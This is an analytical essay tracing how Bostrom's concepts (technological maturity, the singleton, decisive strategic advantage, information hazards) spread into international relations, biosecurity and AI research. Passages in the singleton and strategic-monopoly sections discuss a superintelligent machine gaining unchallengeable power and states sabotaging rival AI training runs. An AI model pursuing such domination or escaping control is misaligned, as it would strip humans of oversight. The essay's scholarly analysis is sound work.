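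He also offers support from other moral views. The philosopher Robert Adams regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Others believe we have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Both views give us strong reasons to prevent extinction. They give us weaker reasons to prevent stagnation, because much of Adams's project, including a more just and peaceful society and the development of artistic traditions, could continue without new technology, though the search for scientific knowledge would be harder to continue. Cremer and Kemp make a similar point about longtermism, arguing that these other moral views explain why extinction matters, but not why the very long-term future should dominate our decisions.

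They propose studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which societies are good. People who disagree about the quiet society could then still work together on pandemics. The drawback is that a permanent world dictatorship would be harder to classify, because it might not kill many people and calling it a catastrophe requires a judgement about how people should live. Bostrom accepts that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept and compares it to "democracy". We can tell without a value judgement that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, though other cases require one.

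*Endgame Philosophy* goes further, arguing that Bostrom's definition makes glorious posthuman futures "obligatory" rather than merely possible. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, since Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. The claim is fairer when applied to the definition and maxipok together. The chapter also summarises Bostrom's concern as extinction and anything that stops humanity reaching "a transhuman condition". That summary describes his 2013 standard, which is about capability, in the language he used in 2002.

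### Ord's definition

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition mentions neither posthumanity nor technological maturity. Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity can't recover, and a dystopia it can't escape.

Ord's definition keeps the basic structure of Bostrom's, in which humanity's potential far exceeds its present achievements and the worst events are those that permanently cut it off from most of that potential. Cremer and Kemp therefore treat Ord's definition as a less technical reworking of the same approach. *Endgame Philosophy* also says that a plateau is an existential failure under Ord's definition.

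However, it classifies some cases differently. If people stop developing technology but remain free to resume, they seem to keep their long-term potential, so the quiet society is no longer a catastrophe from the start. It becomes one if its rulers make the decision irreversible, or when humanity dies out. Under Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation, it counts as a catastrophe as long as humanity never reaches technological maturity.

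Ord's wording also makes the value judgement less visible. We can't say how much potential a society has lost without deciding which futures are worth having, yet "potential" sounds like something everyone would want to protect. Bostrom's term at least made his standard explicit enough to criticize. More recent criticism has shifted to Ord's term. *Philosophy Against the Present*, for example, treats the idea of humanity's potential as crucial to longtermism.

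The new definition shows that even a leading member of the originating community could explain existential risk without Bostrom's term "technological maturity". *Endgame Philosophy* quotes a definition by Torres, who used to work in the field, that also omits the term. It defines an existential risk as any event that permanently stops us from using a large portion of our "cosmic endowment". This definition is at least as ambitious as Bostrom's.

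### The phrase in other settings

Bostrom kept using the term. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), he imagines a world that has reached technological maturity and solved its main practical problems, and asks what would give people's lives purpose when machines can do every useful task better. He had treated reaching maturity in good order as success in the 2013 paper, and in the book he starts from that point to consider a different set of worries. This shows that the term is useful for more than classifying risks, but Bostrom's own continued use of it isn't evidence that outsiders have adopted it.

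The concept would suit research on extraterrestrial civilisations, since older civilisations might have had time to develop every feasible technology, but that field already had its own measure. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by whether they use energy on the scale of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Bostrom's term refers instead to what a civilisation could do. Energy use is the more practical measure for astronomers, because a civilisation that doesn't use its capabilities may produce nothing a telescope can detect.

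Engineers use almost the same phrase differently, calling a technology mature when it is ready for reliable use. NASA's technology readiness scale runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where a system has worked successfully in actual missions. The engineering sense applies to a single device or system, while Bostrom's applies to a whole civilisation, so a solar panel can reach level 9 in a civilisation far from technological maturity in his sense.

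## The singleton, a world with one highest decision-maker

A singleton is a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) suggests that a civilisation's long-term future may depend on whether it reaches technological maturity as a singleton or as many rivals.

A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory. Because supremacy depends on who else is within reach, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations nearby. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

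### From a world republic to a moral code

Bostrom's examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would be one if nothing else were powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. It might act only to guarantee security, so that people hardly noticed it. A singleton can also contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

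Other kinds of singleton have no ruler. Advanced cultures might all come to accept the same basic values, and Bostrom would then count the values and everyone who holds them as one "agency". A moral code might also spread because it is self-enforcing. If its followers must favour one another, outsiders gain by joining once enough people follow it.

Bostrom gives no model of this, but a simple one shows what it requires. Let p be the share of people who follow the code, b the benefit of being favoured by everyone, and c the cost of obeying. People who only pretend to obey get the benefit without the cost, unless others catch them, which happens with probability q. Obeying is better than pretending when

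p × q × b > c.

If b is 10, c is 3 and monitoring is perfect (q = 1), the code spreads by itself once 30% of people follow it. If monitoring catches only half of the pretenders, the threshold rises to 60%. If it catches fewer than 30% of them, pretending is always the better choice and the code can't be self-enforcing.

These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each party has a reason not to. Bostrom wants one name for such different structures because he thinks intelligent species with this ability may develop very differently from species without it.

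### Advantages and dangers

An arms race is the clearest example of what a singleton could prevent. Two states may both prefer peace and low military spending, yet each buys weapons because it can't trust the other. A singleton has no rival to arm against. Bostrom lists three other problems that it might solve:

- Competing groups might race to settle space and burn up its resources in the process, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts.
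- A state, an elite or even one person might be first to obtain a powerful technology and use it to harm everyone else. A singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.
- Evolution might favour traits that make the future terrible. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

The main danger is that the singleton turns out to be bad. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, some of its people can emigrate, other countries may overtake it or intervene, and its reformers have better societies to copy. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. A good singleton might reduce the risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies. Bostrom also expects some singletons to add costly bureaucracy. Trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous where opponents are powerful, and trying to prevent one could also be dangerous.

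Some global problems can be solved without a singleton. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, independent states agreed to phase out the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have largely done so. But a country that cheated could gain little and could not take over the world. Bostrom's case is more convincing for technologies that would give a cheater a decisive lead.

### Will a singleton eventually form?

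The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005, Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not". His historical evidence is the trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international institutions. He also thinks better surveillance, lie detection and mind control could make a singleton easier to establish and perhaps permanently stable, though cryptography could make some centralised kinds harder to form. A group with a large lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. Alternatively, support for a singleton might grow gradually or after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the world wars.

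In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), the American international-relations theorist Alexander Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, most of them tribes. It now has fewer than 200. The number has halved about 11.6 times, or once every 430 years on average. At that pace, going from 200 units to one would take about another 3,300 years.

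But the trend does not guarantee that the number will fall to one. Wendt replies that sceptics must explain why consolidation would stop before then. He finds it implausible, for example, that two states would balance each other forever. One possible reason it would stop is that fear of outsiders helped many earlier groups unite, and a world state would have no outsiders to fear. The number of states has also risen since the Second World War. Wendt counts this as support for his theory, presumably because peoples who gain recognition as states have less reason to fight. The number of states is a weak test of his theory if both a rise and a fall count as support.

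Bostrom's version of the trend concerns levels of organisation, which can multiply without any becoming supreme. For example, the European Union is a new level above the nation state, but Wendt notes that its members have given up less control over their armed forces than over anything else.

The hypothesis is easier to accept because it has no deadline. If a singleton had a 1% chance of forming each century, the chance of one forming within 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But if humanity also had a 1% chance of dying out each century, the chance of a singleton ever forming would be only about half. Space settlement might also prevent one from forming, because a government formed on Earth after independent colonies had spread would not be the highest authority over all of humanity.

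### One name for a moral code and a tyranny

The broad definition also makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. Suppose five independent routes could lead to a singleton, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Someone could then be fairly confident that a singleton will form without knowing whether to expect a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine.

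The moral code fits the definition worst. Wendt uses the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt's idea that sovereignty belongs to whoever decides what to do when the rules give no clear answer. A moral code can't make that decision. If its followers disagreed about a new technology, they would need a court or leader to settle the matter, and that court or leader would be the highest decision-maker. Without one, a code might coordinate people well for centuries and then fail in the first situation it didn't cover.

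Writers in the originating community also explain the term differently. According to the EA Forum entry on the singleton, humanity has to behave "roughly like a coherent agent". This definition fits a shared moral code but might exclude a dictatorship whose leaders constantly work against each other. The *Singleton* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, another community forum, focuses more on AI and allows for a singleton that destroys civilisation as soon as it takes power.

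The disagreement also came up in an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) introduced the chapter on how one project might come to dominate the world. One participant suggested that a singleton might need only enough power to restrain evolutionary competition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that such a limited singleton would not be very important and that he wasn't sure what it would mean.

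The broad concept is still useful for asking whether competition at the highest level will continue. If it does, arms races and evolutionary pressures may shape the future regardless of what most people want. The concept is much less useful for deciding what to do, because a world republic and a world dictatorship carry very different risks. For instance, MacAskill and Assadi's example against maxipok depends on how authoritarian the world government is, which the word "singleton" doesn't specify.

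### World states, hegemony and unipolarity

International relations already had concepts for extreme concentrations of power. A system is unipolar if one state is much stronger than any other. A hegemon is a leading state that largely sets the rules for others. Neither amounts to a singleton, because other states remain independent and might eventually catch up, but a world state comes much closer.

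In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He argues that the international system will pass through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date.

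Part of Wendt's argument is that war becomes more destructive over time. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each has a reason to seek better arms, and its rivals must copy them or fall behind. Here Wendt builds on Daniel Deudney, whose theory of "nuclear one-worldism" extends Thomas Hobbes's argument for the state. Hobbes thought that individuals need a common power because even the weak can kill the strong, while states are harder to destroy. Deudney argues that nuclear missiles have made states vulnerable too, so it now makes sense for them to organise their security together.

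Deudney considers this outcome probable but not inevitable, and Wendt agrees that weapons alone can't guarantee it. States may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if they would all be safer under a common power, they may not trust one another enough to create it.

Wendt's solution is that people and states also want recognition, meaning that others accept them as having rights and a legitimate standing, and will fight for it if they have to. When two groups recognise each other, they accept limits on how they may treat one another and begin to form a common identity. He expects this process to continue until people accept an authority that protects everyone. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon disputed this conclusion, arguing that very few things, death among them, are beyond human choice. This objection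 is less of a problem for Bostrom, who claims only that a singleton is more likely than not.

Wendt's world state and Bostrom's singleton overlap without being the same:

| | Wendt's world state | Bostrom's singleton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must people accept it as legitimate? | Yes | No |
| What must it control? | Organised violence | Major features of its domain, including taxation |
| Can it be a machine or a moral code? | No | Yes |
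| Do independent space colonies rule it out? | Not discussed | Yes, if they are within reach |

A dictatorship that ruled the world purely by terror would be a singleton but would fail Wendt's test of legitimacy. Wendt's world state could leave tax, education and culture to its member countries, and they could even keep their armies as long as a common authority decided when to use them. A world state this limited might not have enough control to be a singleton.

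Bostrom's concept adds machines, space and the possibility of one order lasting forever. It is weaker on politics, because he says little about why states would give up control of their armies. Wendt tries to explain this with his theory of recognition.

The two lines of work developed separately. Wendt's 2003 article came out three years before the journal version of Bostrom's note, so Wendt can't have drawn on that version. Bostrom cites Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and Robert Wright's *Nonzero*, a book about the growth of social organisation, but not Wendt or Deudney. He therefore missed a chance to connect his concept with a discussion that was attracting more scholars. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reported that the idea was returning to the mainstream of international relations.

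The community, for its part, continued to neglect Deudney's work. His *Bounding Power* (2007) co-won a Book of the Decade award from the International Studies Association, as Cabrera notes in an interview with him. His *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that expansion into space adds to the catastrophic threats humanity faces. According to a review by Bowen, a space-policy scholar, Deudney thinks many visions of a future in space underestimate the potential for violence and totalitarianism. These concerns are very close to the community's own. Yet Cody_Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, had not seen many longtermists or effective altruists engage with the book.

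It is unclear whether later theorists of the world state cite Bostrom. They may have little reason to, since many don't want an authority strong enough to defeat every challenger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *World Government* found that almost nobody in the main academic debates supported a coercive, centralised world government, and described Wendt as something of an outlier.

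### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor with this advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant actor might also have to be safe from any future attack.

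The reading group on the book discussed the United States after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. One participant thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. On this view, the American nuclear monopoly was a terrible threat but not a decisive advantage.

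The group also considered whether a small project could gain such a lead through productivity alone. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need its productivity to rise roughly 10,000-fold to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this requirement too strong, because controlling the right part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of total output. (The increase would take it to $10 trillion, when the world economy produced about $80 trillion a year.)

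*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay on possible routes to world domination, criticises Bostrom for being vague about what counts as a singleton. It proposes a narrower test, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. This keeps most of the singleton's first power, protecting its own supremacy, but drops the requirement to control taxes and territory. The test is easier to apply, but it means that the same weapon can give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group and not to a democracy that would never use it.

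The essay also gives a reason to doubt that one project will get far ahead. Bostrom's early work on decisive advantages came before today's large AI models, which require long and expensive training. If AI takes months or years to become vastly superhuman, several projects may advance at once without any of them gaining a decisive lead.

### Strategic monopoly and AI-enabled coups

A similar idea appears under another name in work on national security. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to that state's will. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its opponents in many ways but can't stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

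Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would not wait for a rival to gain a strategic monopoly through AI. They could hack the rival's AI project and spoil its training runs, or attack its data centres if that failed. Each state would know this and hold back from trying to dominate the others, much as nuclear powers hold back from a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and prefer a world with several responsible powers to one with a strategic monopoly.

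If this form of deterrence works, it gives us a reason to doubt the singleton hypothesis, because it blocks one of Bostrom's main routes to a singleton, though it leaves others open. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, in calmer conditions, countries might slowly develop superintelligence together under joint supervision. If the supervising body became the world's highest decision-maker, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though no state had a strategic monopoly.

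Strategic monopoly closely resembles the singleton, but the evidence that the idea descends from it is indirect. The paper's 52 references include nothing by Bostrom, though they include *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of him, and a dialogue about "pivotal acts" involving Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* attributes that phrase to Yudkowsky and explains it as using a safe AI to halt every competing project, which is very close to using a decisive strategic advantage. The references also include *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Aschenbrenner, who predicted a race between the United States and China for exclusive control of advanced AI.

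The authors also had personal links to the community, so they could easily have met Bostrom's idea without reading his note. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the acknowledgements thank Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But the paper also draws on Cold War history, including American plans to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and "monopoly" was already a common word for the period when only the United States had the bomb. The paper is therefore a plausible but unproven case of uptake of the idea.

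Government language is even weaker evidence. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan presents AI development as a race for "global dominance" in the technology. But a country could dominate the AI industry, as some countries have dominated shipbuilding or oil, without being able to stop every threat to its supremacy.

Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Assadi's criticism of maxipok, issued a report in 2025 on "AI-enabled coups", in which a small group uses AI to seize power. A coup in one country doesn't create a singleton unless that country already dominates the world or goes on to do so. "Concentration of power" is an even broader term, and political writers worried about it long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Both phrases describe dangers that a legislature can address without deciding whether the world will ever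 have a single ruler. Forethought belongs to the longtermist community, so its report shows that insiders are changing their vocabulary rather than that outsiders are adopting the community's ideas.

Writers outside the original community have occasionally used the word "singleton" with its original meaning. *Superintelligent takeover*, Walker's article in the management magazine *Dialogue*, discusses an all-powerful "AI singleton" and suggests that human scruples kept the United States from creating a singleton in the 1940s. The concept certainly came from *Superintelligence*, because Walker states that the article is based heavily on a chapter of that book. However, the article is a summary for managers and doesn't show that they went on to use the concept in their own work.

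More examples would be hard to find with an automated count because "singleton" has other technical meanings. Mathematicians use it for a set with one element, programmers for a class that can have only one instance, and obstetricians for a pregnancy with one baby. A search for "singleton hypothesis" would avoid most of these uses but miss Walker's article, in which the word means exactly what Bostrom intended.

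## Information hazards in biosecurity and AI

Writers in AI research and biosecurity, the work of keeping dangerous organisms and knowledge away from people who would misuse them, use the term "information hazard." Of the six concepts, it has one of the best reputations for having left its original community, supposedly spreading first to biosecurity and later to AI. But biosecurity specialists had been arguing about dangerous knowledge for years before Bostrom named it, and in AI the term often has a narrower meaning.

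### Bostrom's definition and typology

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) limits the concept to harm from true information, which rules out misinformation. For example, a company's false claim that a drug is safe isn't an information hazard, even if it kills patients. Bostrom had already used the term in a 2009 draft of the paper, with nearly the same definition.

Bostrom sorts information hazards in two ways. The first is by how the information reaches people, and four of his six types show the main contrasts:

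- **Data hazard:** specific details create the risk, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details. Once the United States had shown that an atomic bomb was possible, other countries knew that the effort could succeed.
- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but someone points out how useful it is. An attacker has countless options to search through, and a public debate about a country's worst weaknesses narrows the search.
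- **Signalling hazard:** the act of communicating reveals something about the speaker. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, because working on it could make them look like cranks too.

The right response depends on the type of information hazard. Secrecy can work against a data hazard, such as a blueprint, but it does little against an idea hazard once the idea is public, and it can make an attention hazard worse. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

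The second way is by the kind of harm, and most of the examples don't involve weapons. For instance, a review can spoil a film, and genetic tests could damage a health insurance market if customers learned their own risks and insurers didn't.

In another example, hundreds of drivers looking for a music festival reach a junction with damaged signs. Each driver has a 2/3 chance of remembering the right way. There is a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance that the first two both turn the wrong way. If they do, the third driver will reasonably trust them over his own memory, and so will everyone behind him. In thick fog, nobody could see the cars ahead, and about two-thirds of the drivers would get there. True information about what others did has made the group less reliable.

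The concept of an information hazard is broad, which makes it easy to apply but also means that almost any harmful truth qualifies. Bostrom says that he only wants to catalogue the ways information can do harm. He leaves open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, which a biosecurity committee needs to know when it decides whether to publish a paper.

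### Biosecurity before the term

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published an experiment in which they added a gene that affects the immune system to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some readers feared that someone could use the same approach to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and that the world also needed drugs against smallpox.

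The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reviews the debate that followed. In 2003, editors of major life-science journals agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, even though they could not "capture it with lists or definitions". Their position was very close to the idea of an information hazard and came six years before Bostrom's draft.

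A 2004 report from the National Academies, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same technologies can improve human life or help bioterrorists. The Fink Report, named after its chair, Gerald Fink, recommended considering the risks at the earliest stages of research, because scientists have usually discussed their results with colleagues and at conferences by the time they submit a paper. It also recommended that journals and scientists govern publication themselves, without formal regulation.

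The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. Because someone could misuse almost any result in biology, the board defined a narrower category, "dual use research of concern", for work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

Federal policies of 2012 and 2014 turned this category into rules for government-funded research. The rules applied to projects that used one of 15 listed agents or toxins and involved one of seven kinds of experiment. Several speakers told the National Academies that the rules covered some harmless work on listed agents and missed dangerous work on unlisted ones.

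A 2005 paper used a mathematical model to study a hypothetical terrorist attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. A US health official raised concerns, and the journal delayed the paper but then published it unchanged. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and David Relman argued that studies like this usually come from settings with no biosecurity oversight, because no one handles a pathogen and any danger lies entirely in the information.

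Journals rarely withheld anything. The advisory board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The American Society for Microbiology reported that 0.04% of the manuscripts submitted to nine of its journals mentioned the listed agents, and that it rejected none solely because of dual-use concerns. These figures could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors don't recognise them. Imperiale favoured the second explanation because he thought neither editors nor reviewers had the right training.

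The phrase "information hazard" doesn't appear in the introduction to the National Academies' 2017 report or in its discussions of export controls, journals and training. Six years after Bostrom's paper, leading specialists could discuss the whole problem in terms of "dual use" and "sensitive information". They also had a tradition of thinking about it more broadly. Sam Weiss Evans, a Harvard researcher, proposed to the committee that communities rather than individuals should judge how worrying a line of research is. His principles had much in common with the National Academies' 2006 report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*.

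### The 2019 article in *Risk Analysis*

Lewis, Millett and colleagues gave the term a prominent introduction to biosecurity in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019). They quote Bostrom's definition and argue that security rules still focus on physical materials, although biological information is increasingly the greater concern.

They mainly object to treating each case as a choice between openness and secrecy. They argue that the danger also depends on who might use the information and what those people already know. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing an easy discovery does little harm, because those states have probably made it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, the same discovery could give them the one step they couldn't manage alone.

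Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous to publish. Suppose a weapon requires three independent discoveries, and a group has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of making them. Its chance of making all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5%. Publishing the easiest discovery raises that chance only to 5%, while publishing the hardest raises it to 45%. The hardest piece may be a practical technique with many innocent uses, which would not appear on a list of dangerous pathogens.

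They apply this reasoning to the mousepox experiment and two later cases. In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. The US advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, and influenza researchers temporarily paused such work. Critics feared that the details would help someone start a pandemic. Supporters replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and infected people.

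Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", because secrecy "helps" the natural virus by making it harder to monitor, much as publication might help a terrorist. They put the death rate among confirmed human cases at 58%, although their figures, 454 deaths in 860 cases, give 53%. Either rate would be extraordinarily high for a pandemic, but both probably overstate the danger, since people with mild infections are less likely to get tested.

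In the third case, too much caution made it harder to discover that a hazard was much smaller than it first appeared. In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, but this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, they found that the toxin resembled known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

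Lewis and colleagues make three proposals:

1. Researchers should try to predict hazards before they start the work.
2. They should describe how much the information would help both good and bad actors.
3. They should disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

The first follows the Fink Report closely. The second is more useful than a list of agents because it explains why the cases differ. The worst realistic outcome of publishing the botulinum sequence was a new terror weapon that would be hard to use on a large scale. For the mousepox work, it was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation, so publishing it needed a stronger justification.

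The article also advises treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. In the botulinum case, however, caution prolonged the uncertainty. The article partly resolves this tension by adding that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. A researcher who doesn't know how dangerous a result is would then have a reason to share it with a few competent laboratories rather than with nobody.

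The third proposal, to check who gets access to sensitive details or avoid drawing attention to possible misuse, is the hardest to carry out. Researchers can also rely on papers rarely conveying all the practical skill an experiment requires. But Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that restricted access was practically infeasible. Someone would have to hold the data and decide who could see it, and a university would struggle to keep it confidential. Redaction also stops other scientists from checking the result. *Nature* had decided in 2012 not to redact key findings as a general policy.

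Obscurity has also become a weaker defence. Lewis and colleagues suggest that technical jargon may be a barrier, but warn that it may not last as science becomes more accessible. An AI system that explains a specialist paper in plain language removes much of that barrier, though it doesn't give the reader a laboratory or laboratory skills.

### Insiders in another field's journal

Four of the article's five authors, Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett, Anders Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, listed the Future of Humanity Institute as their affiliation. The fifth, Gigi Gronvall, worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Bostrom had also thanked Sandberg for comments on the 2011 paper. The article is therefore mainly evidence that Bostrom's colleagues took his term to a journal in another field.

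Still, the institute had brought in people who already had a place in biosecurity. Gronvall had written a 2013 study of the H5N1 controversy for the Council on Foreign Relations, and the National Academies cite it. Millett had written the National Academies' committee a paper on how other countries and international bodies approach dual-use research. Their involvement gave the term a much better chance of adoption than a philosopher's typology would have had alone.

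The article counts as uptake of the term only by Gronvall. It is even weaker evidence that the idea spread, because biosecurity specialists already knew most of the reasoning. A better test is whether and how people outside the institute used the term afterwards.

### RAND's framework for publication decisions

The clearest later example comes from the Meselson Center, the part of RAND that works on biological threats. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to decide whether the centre should publish potentially dangerous findings. It takes its definition of an information hazard from Bostrom. It also cites the *Risk Analysis* article and a 2021 conference paper on biotechnology that has "information hazards" in its title and shares no authors with that article.

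Because Bostrom's definition is so broad, Atanda and colleagues add a narrower category, the "information hazard of concern". This is information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. They describe this definition as synonymous with the US government's definition of dual-use research of concern.

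The term "information hazard" has a practical advantage for RAND, however. US policies mainly cover laboratory work on particular agents, but RAND's researchers also write reports about AI in biology or "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Like the milk-supply model, such a report can be dangerous even if no one handled a pathogen to produce it. "Information hazard" describes that problem directly, while "dual-use research" suggests an experiment.

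Under the procedure, a project leader answers a short set of questions before submitting a proposal. If the project goes ahead, the leader answers a longer set within eight weeks, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner. The leader answers both sets again at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard. Some questions cover benefits, including any that would be lost if the centre withheld the results.

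Project leaders score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a risk group with a recommended response:

| Risk group | Recommended response |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Proceed, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research but share the results only with people who need them |
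| Critical | Do not do the research |

A study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group.

The grid's weak point is its treatment of very unlikely disasters. An event that would kill a million people causes 100 expected deaths at a probability of 0.01% and 10,000 at a probability of 1%, yet both probabilities get the lowest likelihood score. Atanda and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend calculating expected values directly for such cases, which are also the ones that matter most to people worried about existential risk.

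The framework clearly takes the term from Bostrom, but it is less certain that the framework has changed practice. The working paper describes trials of the questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on real RAND projects. It also recommends that an organisation's leaders require the assessment, which doesn't establish that the requirement is in force. If the centre has adopted it, this would be one of the few cases in which an institution changed its procedures under one of Bostrom's own terms.

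RAND also has some connection to the term's original community. Gifts from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, partly funded the work, though RAND says its donors have no influence over findings. Established figures in biosecurity were among the experts who commented on the draft, so the term had at least reached people who built their careers on the older vocabulary.

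Meanwhile, US government policy had developed without the concept of information hazards. Atanda and colleagues list six earlier policies on dual-use research, the first from 2012, and a May 2025 executive order as the current policy. The titles refer to "dual use research of concern", "potential pandemic pathogens" and "the safety of biological research", but none mentions information hazards.

### A narrower meaning in AI

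In AI, "information hazard" has also come to mean something closer to a privacy breach. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a taxonomy of the risks from language models, with information hazards as one of six areas. The category covers models that reveal private or sensitive information that was in their training data, such as somebody's home address, or that they correctly infer, such as a person's religion. Like Bostrom's definition, it requires the information to be true, so the name very probably comes from him.

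Later researchers copied both the category and its name. *Do-Not-Answer*, a 2023 collection of prompts that a careful model should refuse, uses "information hazards" for requests that would expose private details about individuals or sensitive information about organisations and governments.

These leaks fit Bostrom's definition, since they involve true information that can harm someone. He mentions the "dissemination of data to the wrong parties" as one way to subdivide the risks from information systems, and he worried that a future dictator might look through old emails and search queries for evidence of disloyalty. But leaks are a small part of his typology. The AI taxonomy puts most deliberate misuse in a separate category, "malicious uses".

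As a result, the same phrase can refer to different dangers. If a language model gave instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, a biosecurity specialist would call that a typical information hazard, while someone using the AI taxonomy might classify it under malicious uses. A developer could report good results on "information hazards" because its model doesn't reveal people's addresses, but those results would be almost no evidence of whether the model could help a bioterrorist. Counts of papers that contain the term will also mix the two meanings.

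The AI researchers adopted the term "information hazard" but only part of the idea. They kept the general point that true information can do harm, but dropped most of the distinctions in Bostrom's typology. For instance, an attention hazard has no obvious place in a category built around leaks, because it involves information that is already public.

People online now often use the popular form "infohazard" for a dangerous piece of information, and sometimes for an idea that supposedly harms anyone who understands it, whereas Bostrom defined the term as the risk from spreading information. The difference has caused confusion even in the original community. An editor of the EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry replaced an earlier definition because it called the information itself dangerous and didn't require the information to be true. Biosecurity specialists also know the short form, since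 Atanda and colleagues included "info-hazards" among their literature search terms.

### Secrecy and deference to insiders

A claim that information is hazardous can be very hard to check, because explaining in detail why a result is dangerous may spread the danger. Outsiders therefore often have to take the claim on trust. Critics worry that this gives insiders a respectable reason to hide things and demand deference.

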